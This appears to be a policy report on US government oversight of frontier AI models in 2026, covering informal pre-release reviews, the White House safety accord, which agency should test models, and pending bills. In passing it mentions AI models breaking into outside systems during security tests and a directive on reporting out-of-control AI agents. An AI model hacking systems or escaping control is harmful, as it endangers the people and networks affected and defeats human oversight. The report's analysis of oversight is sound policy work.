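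CAISI then tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the public release, which followed two days later. A White House official denied that the administration had made any such decision. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks (Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026)).

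There was no formal decision for OpenAI to appeal. It was legally free to ignore the request, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models for weeks. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asked in *License to model* (2026) how voluntary the review could be after that. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the president's order.

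### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework was supposed to replace these improvised reviews with a repeatable process. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House had sent a draft to the leading developers for comment by late July. The companies under review could therefore influence rules that customers, outside researchers and smaller developers could not read. The administration completed the framework in August and kept the text secret. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not released it.

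The White House had been more open about other parts of the same order. In July it publicly launched Gold Eagle, a Treasury-led clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate fixes for software flaws that AI has found.

According to De Mooy, outsiders could not learn what makes a model "covered", when the 30-day period starts, whether officials can extend it, or what happens when it runs out. About 100 organizations had early access to restricted models by August, but the government had not published its criteria for choosing them. Officials had also reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments.

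The lack of published criteria makes planning difficult for developers. A company that expects to finish training a model in October and wants to sell it in November can ask the government whether the model is likely to be covered, but it can't work out the answer itself, as it could if the rule were a public threshold for computing power. A hospital that depends on the company's older model has no one to ask, and may not learn of a restriction until the service stops.

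### The September accord

During the summer, AI models broke into outside computer systems in several security tests, and calls for regulation grew. The administration considered creating an industry-backed regulator but first sought promises from the companies. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

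The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, especially for hacking and for biological and chemical threats. An internal team is to check that these controls work and fix any problems. The companies also promised outside audits and board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Trump made the agreement public by posting its text on social media.

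The accord is much weaker than a regulation. The president described the approach as corporate "self-policing". PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* pointed out that it has no penalties and does not oblige companies to publish their audit results. The accord also shifted the emphasis from officials who examine a model before release to auditors the companies hire. An auditor can visit more often than a government tester and look at more than hacking. But the accord gives no official the power to act if an auditor finds something alarming.

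### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from Commerce, which ran the tests in June and July, or from the Treasury or Homeland Security, which helped design the framework. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff.

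Trump cited no statute in his announcement. The Force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI, review existing laws and recommend what the government should do, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Under its charter, it must address threats while preventing overregulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Asianet Newsable summarized in *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

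The Force soon began giving instructions anyway. On 10 October it told developers to report incidents with out-of-control AI agents to federal authorities immediately or face the consequences, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. A week later Clayton said in an interview that Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat", but the Force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The earlier instruction was probably more a warning than a legal requirement.

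In October, Scott Kupor, the Force's vice chair, suggested a more definite arrangement in which outside auditors would report to company boards, and officials could check the results and take enforcement action. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said the government would not simply take the companies' word that they had done their safety work.

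On 3 December the Force met the six companies and announced deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are to follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

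The companies have four weeks to find an auditor, and they will hire one up to a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor hired this early could help a company design good controls, but would later be judging partly its own work. The reported statement mentions no penalty for a company that misses the deadline.

### The charge of licensing without law

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, even if no single one does. The president's officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, which is what a licensing authority does. Conner accepts that the controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he worries about what an administration could do with the same power in secret. It could name the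 Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while allowing the sale of a model from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to detect either without a published list of partners or written reasons for the decisions.

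Critics on the right made a similar complaint. The libertarian Cato Institute argued that with the June controls, the government fell short on two principles of the rule of law, that people should be able to know the rules and that they should be able to adjust to them in advance. It also had serious doubts about a third, that officials should have clear authority for what they do. It added that like cases should be treated alike, so if hacking ability was the reason for the letter to Anthropic, other developers with similar models should have received one too.

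The charge fits June and early July well, when Anthropic needed a licence and OpenAI delayed a product until officials were satisfied. Whether it fits the period after August is harder to judge, because the framework is secret and could be either a consultation or a veto. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) take the harsher view in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They write that the MONITOR Act, a new Senate bill that would require approval before the release of an advanced model, would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

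Yet many of the critics do not object to the government having the power to block models. On the day of the ban, Anthropic said it supported giving the government the ability to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. A company that applies for an ordinary licence normally knows the standard it must meet, gets reasons for the decision and can challenge a refusal. In 2026 developers faced a burden similar to licensing but had few of these protections.

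### The case for speed, flexibility and secrecy

The administration's strongest argument is speed. Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released Fable, whereas a new regulation usually takes months of notice and comment, and Congress may also take a long time to act. If the Amazon technique had turned a popular product into a cyberweapon, as Sacks believed, even a week's delay could have done great harm.

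Informal control is also flexible. Officials let trusted partners return to Mythos after two weeks and accepted a wide release of GPT-5.6 after 13 days, both well within the 30 days that the American AI Security Act would allow for a first review. They can also change a test as soon as a new model makes it obsolete. Kessler told Congress he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". Clayton and Kupor argue that if the United States slowed down, other countries would carry on. Clayton compares the administration's approach to the early years of aviation, when the government promoted flying and safety together. The comparison only partly supports informal control, because American regulators certify aircraft under a statute and publish the standards.

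Some secrecy is also easy to defend, because a public list of hacking tests would show attackers which methods worry the government and let developers train their models to do well on those tests. De Mooy agrees that some technical detail should stay classified. But she points out that officials have long published simple thresholds in export rules, such as encryption key length, while keeping their assessment methods secret. The government could do the same for AI by stating which abilities trigger a review, how long a review lasts and what the possible outcomes are.

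The government could also act quickly under a law. Conner proposes that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Under such a statute, Lutnick could still have sent his letter on 12 June, but he would have had to give Anthropic his reasons and perhaps defend them before a judge.

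## Choosing between an intelligence agency and a civilian agency

In May 2026 the White House was considering having the NSA, the National Cyber Director's office and the director of national intelligence lead a review of new models, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). Executive Order 14409 then let the NSA director decide which models count as covered. But CAISI, a civilian body, tested Fable 5's safeguards and GPT-5.6 that summer. A law would have to settle which kind of agency holds access and which agencies only help.

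### Five possible access holders

The NSA breaks into foreign networks and also protects the US government's most sensitive systems. Its staff can judge whether an attack written by a model would work against a real target, and they already have clearances and secure buildings. They know much less about whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. The NSA is very secretive, but some of its secrets have still leaked. Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied a large number of its files in 2013, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing its hacking tools in 2016. In 2025 the agency went through a politically motivated purge of its leadership, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

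The director of national intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies but has few people who could test a model. The office would be more useful for settling disputes between agencies. The office is also exposed to politics. In June, Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence experience, its acting director. Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Democrats feared Pulte would use surveillance records against the president's opponents. Jay Clayton, who now holds the post, also leads the president's Super Intelligence Force.

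Some of the Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons. They have supercomputers, as well as physicists, chemists and biologists with security clearances, so they are the best place to test whether a model helps someone develop a nuclear weapon. Even the questions in such a test may be secret. The laboratories have less experience than the NSA in attacking computer networks.

CISA has a purely defensive mission, so it has no reason to keep a software flaw secret. But the Brennan Center reported in June that the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. In November, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA, $77 million more than the year before, according to MeriTalk. The proposal includes more than $60 million to fill critical posts and at least $5 million for security testing with AI. The money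 would help, but CISA would need years to replace the experience it has lost.

CAISI has tested more frontier models than any other American agency is publicly known to have tested. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that it can also borrow specialists from several agencies through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a group it oversees. But it lacks a basis in statute. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, would provide one and authorize $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Hatheway doubts that CAISI is independent of the industry, since it describes itself as the companies' main contact in government. It may not be independent of the White House either. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated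 Press report that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The table compares the five roughly, on the basis of their missions and recent history.

| Agency | Expertise | Clearances and secure facilities | Secrecy | Public trust | Range of risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Excellent on hacking | Excellent | Very high, with some serious leaks | Low since the Snowden leaks | Narrow |
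| Director of national intelligence | Coordination, little testing | Excellent | Very high | Low | Broad, but only security threats |
| Energy Department laboratories | Excellent on nuclear and other weapons science | Excellent | High | Moderate | Fairly broad |
| CISA | Good on network defence, but depleted | Good | Moderate | Moderate | Narrow |
| CAISI | Good on measurement and model testing | Limited, mostly borrowed | Low by tradition, higher since June | Moderate, but few people know it | Potentially the broadest |

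### Why a tester should not also be a user

Suppose an NSA team tests an unreleased model and finds that it can reliably break into a common brand of router. The testers would have reason to warn the manufacturer and perhaps ask for the model's release to be delayed, but their colleagues who spy on foreign governments could use the finding to get into thousands of networks.

This conflict could bias a review in either direction. The agency might play down the danger, because if the developer trains the ability out of the model, the agency loses it too. Or it might exaggerate the danger and delay the public release, because the ability is most useful while nobody else has it. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done either with an AI model, but its test results are secret, so outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

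The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump's 5 June directive to make frontier models widely available to security staff, makes the conflict sharper. It gave the agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules and close the gap between the models the public can use and those their own staff can use. The NSA director, acting for the defense secretary, and the director of national intelligence had the same deadline for submitting standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The NSA director therefore helps write the tests, decides which commercial models the government reviews, and runs an agency under orders to adopt such models quickly.

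NSPM-11 also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system the military depends on. That is sensible for soldiers in the field, but an overseer who discovers a dangerous fault may want the developer to withdraw a model within hours, as Anthropic did in June. An agency that both reviews the model and relies on it would have to choose between these aims.

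If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law permits. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing, and must report each exception to two White House aides within 30 days. The memorandum prohibits unlawful surveillance and makes the heads of agencies responsible for civil liberties, but it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls this "lip service". Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in his *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026) that a model built only to find flaws in critical infrastructure poses less risk to privacy than a general-purpose model that compiles everything known about a citizen. Frontier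 models can do both, so an agency that obtains one to find flaws could also use it to compile information about citizens.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The government already has a procedure for a similar conflict. When an agency discovers a software flaw that the manufacturer does not know about, the government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose the flaw so that it can be fixed or keep it secret for spying. Under a charter that the White House published in 2017, the agency submits the flaw to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies a board from the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and civilian departments such as Commerce and Treasury. The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence against the harm if someone else found it, considering how widely people use the product and how likely they are to install a fix. If the members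 cannot agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. Every year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

A similar board could decide what happens to dangerous abilities that testers find in a model. It would give civilian departments a say and create a record that a watchdog could inspect. But the existing process has limits. The NSA runs the secretariat, though it is one of the agencies with the most to gain from secrecy. Agreements with foreign partners or companies can keep a flaw out of the process, and a nondisclosure agreement with an AI developer might do the same. The charter is also a policy that a president can rewrite, although Congress requires annual reports. When the government first published figures, it reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year but did not report how many it had kept secret.

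Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm. The NSA had reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before it learned that its attack tool had been stolen and warned the company. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack used the tool against unpatched computers, including many in British hospitals.

AI also increases the number of flaws to review. Lau, Frame and Lennett report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source software in a single month. A board that discusses flaws one at a time cannot keep up with that, so it would need a default rule, such as automatic disclosure unless an agency objects within a few days. The process also doesn't address the more basic problem that a model can keep finding new flaws after the board has dealt with the old ones.

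### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which is a large customer of AI companies. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use," and negotiations failed.

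On 27 February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would exclude Anthropic. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. His department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. Trump had also ordered every federal agency to stop using them.

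Hegseth relied on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. The first statute defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. A federal judge in California suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic in August, because a company that openly enforces the terms of its contract is not sabotaging or subverting a system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim".

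The second statute is broader and also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. He also found that the contract dispute had caused the exclusion, not the company's public advocacy of AI safety. Judge Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now punish any contractor for enforcing lawful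 restrictions the government disliked.

In October, 17 former national security officials urged the full appeals court to reconsider the Anthropic ruling, arguing that Hegseth had decided first and found his reasons later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

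Whoever wins, the dispute is a strong argument against giving the Defense Department control over releases. If the NSA had to review Anthropic's next model, its director would answer to the same secretary who tried to exclude the company. Even a fair finding against the model would look like revenge, and other developers might drop restrictions on military use to avoid a hostile review. A tester may also advise a developer to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, yet under the appeals ruling the same department could treat trained refusals as a supply chain risk.

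The Pentagon's behaviour suggests that it values these models highly. Lau, Frame and Lennett note that the NSA reportedly kept its access to Mythos under a limited waiver. The NSA would be a knowledgeable tester, but hardly a neutral one, because it wants to use the model itself.

### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026 by House members Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give the NSA the central role. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release, and do so again before releasing a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological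 or radiological weapons.

A release would generally depend on the NSA's recommendations, so in practice the agency would both have access to the models and do most of the oversight, while Commerce would set the rules. Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House intelligence subcommittee that deals with the NSA, which may help explain the choice of the NSA.

Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack security clearances. This matters for some tests, because a tester who cannot see intelligence about foreign hackers may not know which attacks matter most. But the government can clear civilians, and CAISI's agreements already allow classified testing. His argument about outside testers' capacity is weaker, because security agencies are short of experts too. NSPM-11 directs them to use special pay and hiring powers and to set up a reserve of AI specialists from outside government. Gottheimer's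 argument therefore supports having a government tester with cleared staff, but that tester need not be the NSA.

The bill would also take the NSA well beyond its expertise. The agency would depend on scientists from the Energy Department's laboratories or elsewhere to review biological risks, but it would still make the recommendation. Another difficulty is that the review applies to models. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) recommended reviewing developers instead, because a system's abilities also come from the software around the model and the computing power it can use. A developer could make a reviewed model much better at hacking by giving it new tools, and it is debatable whether that would count as a substantial modification.

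### What a security review can miss

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center objects that a security framing hides risks to consumers and civil rights. Two lawsuits described by Lau, Frame and Lennett show the kind of harm he means. In June, a federal judge let most claims proceed in a lawsuit accusing the software company Workday of discriminating through AI tools that screen job applicants. Florida sued OpenAI the same month, alleging that it misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and exposed children to material on self-harm and eating disorders. An NSA review would not normally look for either problem, but a company could still advertise that its model had passed a government test.

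Hatheway also wants evaluators outside the intelligence agencies to examine data privacy and the reliability of information. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian systems, so products that everyone uses may end up with a level of risk that the armed forces accept. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, published by Tech Policy Press, Merve Hickok argues that secret evaluations by an intelligence agency undermine public confidence, both in the United States and abroad.

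Pre-release review should probably concentrate on severe and irreversible harm, as long as the law states clearly that passing it does not certify a model as fair or safe for consumers. Discrimination often depends on how a customer uses a model, which nobody can fully test before release, and courts and consumer agencies can act afterwards. A bank theft or an epidemic is much harder to put right. A civilian agency would not automatically examine a wider range of harms than an intelligence agency. CAISI's focus has been similarly narrow.

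### Ways to limit the conflict

The NSA could put its testers and hackers in separate units, with different managers and computer systems. It already has a cybersecurity directorate and an AI Security Center. But both units would answer to one director, who could later merge them. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive work to a separate agency. The NSA instead combined its offensive and defensive staff in 2016, then created its current cybersecurity directorate in 2019.

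**A ban on operational use.** Congress could prohibit an agency from using test access for spying or military operations. An agency that wanted the model for its own work would have to buy it separately, on terms the developer had agreed to. This would do little more than delay the NSA, because NSPM-11 already promises it early purchases. Access logs could reveal a tester who copied the model or ran it against a foreign network, but not one who told a colleague which kind of flaw to look for. The ban would therefore need a rule requiring the agency to report flaws found during tests to the manufacturer by default.

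A civilian body such as CAISI could hold the access and write the overall assessment, while a small cleared group from the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories ran the classified tests. TRAINS is already a rough version of this. This arrangement makes the best use of the expertise in the table and keeps the final judgment away from the agency with the strongest interest in the result. The NSA could still help developers protect model weights from foreign spies, as *After Mythos* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposes, without judging their models.

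The weakness of this arrangement is that the civilian head depends on the intelligence cell. If the cell reports that a model is dangerous but cannot show the head its evidence, the head can only accept the finding or ignore it. The head and several senior staff would need full clearances, and someone outside the NSA would have to be able to repeat a contested test. Federally funded research centres, nonprofit organizations that do technical work for the government, could supply such people. A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would have the Defense Department designate some of these centres as outside assessors, with NIST publishing the criteria for trusted partners. But the assessors would then depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

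Nguyen and colleagues propose three tiers of disclosure, which would let the public and the developer learn the result of a review while the intelligence behind it stayed classified. De Mooy wants developers to receive a written explanation of the evidence and reasoning, with narrow redactions, and a right of appeal to another authority. This would make it harder for an agency to present its interest in using a model as a safety concern, but it would not settle who decides what is secret. If the NSA classifies the results of its own tests, it can also classify the evidence of its own mistakes. A civilian lead agency would therefore need the right to challenge a classification before someone who works for neither agency.

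## Placing the overseer in a cabinet department

The quickest way to put a civilian agency in charge is to use an existing department. CAISI has been part of the Commerce Department from the start, and most of the frontier AI bills now before Congress would keep oversight there. The AI Kill Switch Act would place it in the Department of Homeland Security instead. The president can dismiss either secretary at any time, and people disagree about whether that makes a department a good place for an overseer.

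### The attractions of a department

An order blocking a model can cut off customers around the world, as the June controls on Anthropic did, so someone should be accountable for it. A cabinet secretary answers to an elected president, and Congress can question the secretary in public. Howard Lutnick, for example, is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December as lawmakers look into how Nvidia chips may have reached China, according to Hashim and colleagues. Members of an expert commission might understand AI better, but voters would find it harder to punish them for a bad decision.

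Departments also have legal powers that a new agency would lack until Congress granted them. Commerce already had export rules, investigators and penalties, which let Lutnick act quickly against Fable 5. But those rules fit AI models badly, and LawAI concluded from the episode that Congress urgently needs to pass a law written for them. Such a law could give the same powers to any agency, so this advantage would not last.

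Speed is a more durable advantage. A secretary can sign an order within hours, whereas a commission's members usually have to meet and vote. A secretary can also use the department's lawyers, secure buildings and contacts with allied governments.

This option also wouldn't require building a new agency. CAISI already has testers, some access to classified facilities and agreements with the five major American developers. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, the White House opposed any new federal body to write rules for AI. The sponsors of the Great American AI Act built their draft on CAISI instead. Given the White House's opposition, the president is more likely to sign a bill that expands CAISI than one that creates a new agency.

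An existing department can still be slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, Homeland Security, the established department responsible for writing the rule, still had no settled definition of the incidents they must report.

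### Political pressure, promotion and rank

A secretary who wants to stay in office has a reason to give the president welcome news. The secretary can distort oversight without changing any test result, by postponing a test, keeping a report secret, or replacing the official who wrote it. If the president is quarrelling with one developer and friendly with another, outsiders may suspect favouritism even when the testers have treated both alike.

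Commerce also exists to help business. Its main mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that this could conflict with CAISI's priority of safety. CAISI has the same conflict on a smaller scale, because Lutnick told it to resist burdensome foreign regulation of the companies it tests. The Interior Department had a similar problem with offshore oil. One bureau both collected drilling revenue and policed drilling safety, until the department broke it up after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster.

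Some members of Congress have therefore considered moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department. Energy has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But the other departments have interests of their own. Defense, for instance, wants to use the models and has fought one of their developers in court. Moving CAISI would replace one conflict of interest with another, and legislators would have to decide which is easier to control. Commerce is at least open about wanting American products to sell, and much of the evidence about that interest is public.

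CAISI's low rank is a separate weakness. The centre is part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, so a warning from CAISI's director normally has to go through the head of NIST to reach the secretary. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would establish CAISI in law and require a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Text from the House Science Committee would keep the centre inside NIST for now, with the secretary acting through an under secretary.

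### CAISI's directors and its influence in 2026

In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns was a respected former Anthropic researcher, and Transformer reported that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Letting someone who had just left a company lead the tests of its models was a legitimate concern. But a rule barring him from decisions on Anthropic could have addressed it, and would have applied equally to someone from OpenAI or Google.

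His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since doubled as acting director, according to the Associated Press report that PBS News carried on 8 November. An acting director with another full-time job is poorly placed to argue with a secretary or negotiate with a company that wants to limit a test.

CAISI's strongest asset was its technical staff, whom many considered among the best in Washington. In July they still included Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI. The Associated Press reported in November that people had left the centre, but did not name them. Such experts are hard to replace at government salaries, and they have little reason to stay if nobody acts on their findings.

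The public also learned less about CAISI's work as the year went on. In May, Commerce removed the description of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and by August members of Congress were asking why. This secrecy weakens the argument from accountability, since voters cannot judge a secretary's decision without some idea of the evidence.

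The controls on Fable 5 also raise doubt about who was accountable. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Commerce took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities, but Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision. By its account, the decision resulted from a struggle among people the president listens to, including David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick, who signed the letter, apparently had less influence.

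Transformer's account is hard to reconcile with Jeffrey Kessler's testimony that the decision rested on the government's own risk assessment. If Transformer is right, the law let Congress question a secretary about a decision that people outside the department had made.

CAISI had some influence through its tests of Anthropic's safeguards and GPT-5.6, but it ran those tests after political officials had restricted the models. No developer or federal official was legally required to follow CAISI's advice.

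### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press based its November report on two former officials, who said CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the industry. The report gives no example of this, but an informal arrangement is hard to check because there may be no written instruction for a congressional committee to request.

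Others told the Associated Press that a closer connection to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about its low rank, since a warning that goes directly to the White House cannot be held up in NIST. Britain's experience gives some support to this argument. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute seems to have more influence in government than CAISI does.

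By November, CAISI showed little sign of such benefits. It still had no permanent director, and its basic budget was unchanged. It may be too early to expect the benefits, but a president can listen to testers without having White House staff supervise them. A law could require CAISI to send serious findings to the president, the secretary and the relevant committees of Congress at the same time and in the same words. That would let CAISI reach the president directly and make it harder for anyone to soften its warnings.

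CAISI's bad record in 2026 does not prove that a department can never house a good tester. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, part of the Transportation Department, crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. Britain's institute is also part of a government department. No statute required CAISI to publish, and its budget was not protected, so officials could silence it without breaking any law. Congress could correct both problems and leave CAISI in the Commerce Department. Protecting the director would be harder, because an official who serves at the secretary's pleasure can lose the job over an unwelcome report.

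### Tracing the budget figures

In November, the Associated Press put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. In July, Transformer had put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million and Britain's at almost six times as much. Transformer's figure for CAISI is higher because it includes the $10 million that Congress had appropriated plus half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund that was spread over two years.

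The two sources imply a British budget of roughly $80 million (eight times $10 million) to $90 million (six times $15 million). The eightfold gap is the better long-term guide, because the loan covers only two years. Britain's institute also had more than three times CAISI's staff in July.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most House appropriators allowed at the time. Lawmakers had wanted closer to the $100 million in the Great American AI Act draft, but a procedural rule stopped them. Even $100 million would only be an authorization, so CAISI could not hire anyone with it until Congress appropriated the money.

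Even a strict testing law can fail if the agency's budget is too small to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would require developers to have CAISI test their models before release, but would let them go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. It concluded that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to test their models. If each review needs twelve testers for most of a month, as in the thirty-day schedule described earlier, CAISI would need 36 testers when three developers finish models in the same month. With fewer, it would miss deadlines, and developers could release models without a completed review.

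### Five bills and their overseers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. It was later split into eleven bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The rules for frontier developers went into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the same two members introduced in the House on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party.

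On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting, but the revision would let states keep laws that protect people better than federal law does. She had not published the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She was still talking to Obernolte in early December, but he had not formally joined the new version.

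Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy wrote the SAFE AI Act draft, and Maloy is its only Republican backer. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. A dash in the table marks a point on which the sponsors' statements and press accounts give no detail.

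| Bill | Office | Who tests | Who may block a model, and on what finding | Appeal | Money | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | CAISI, moved out of NIST but still in Commerce | Licensed private auditors | Auditors only recommend changes | – | $100 million a year authorized for 2027–2029 | – |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Licensed private auditors | Commerce secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing at Commerce, then federal court after a final order | No appropriation; fees pay for a register of developers | Emergency power at once; main rules within 180 days; most company duties after a year or more |
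| FRONTIER Act, November revision | New regulator in Commerce | Licensed private auditors | The government, if a model is dangerous | – | – | – |
| MONITOR Act, December | New regulator in Commerce | Private auditors | The government, which must approve each advanced model before release | – | – | – |
| SAFE AI Act draft | New regulator in Commerce, with powers for CAISI | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Sponsors promise due process | – | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
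| AI Kill Switch Act, July | No new office; Homeland Security acts through CISA | No tests required | Homeland Security secretary, on finding that a serious incident has happened | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | None | Shutdown rules due within 90 days |

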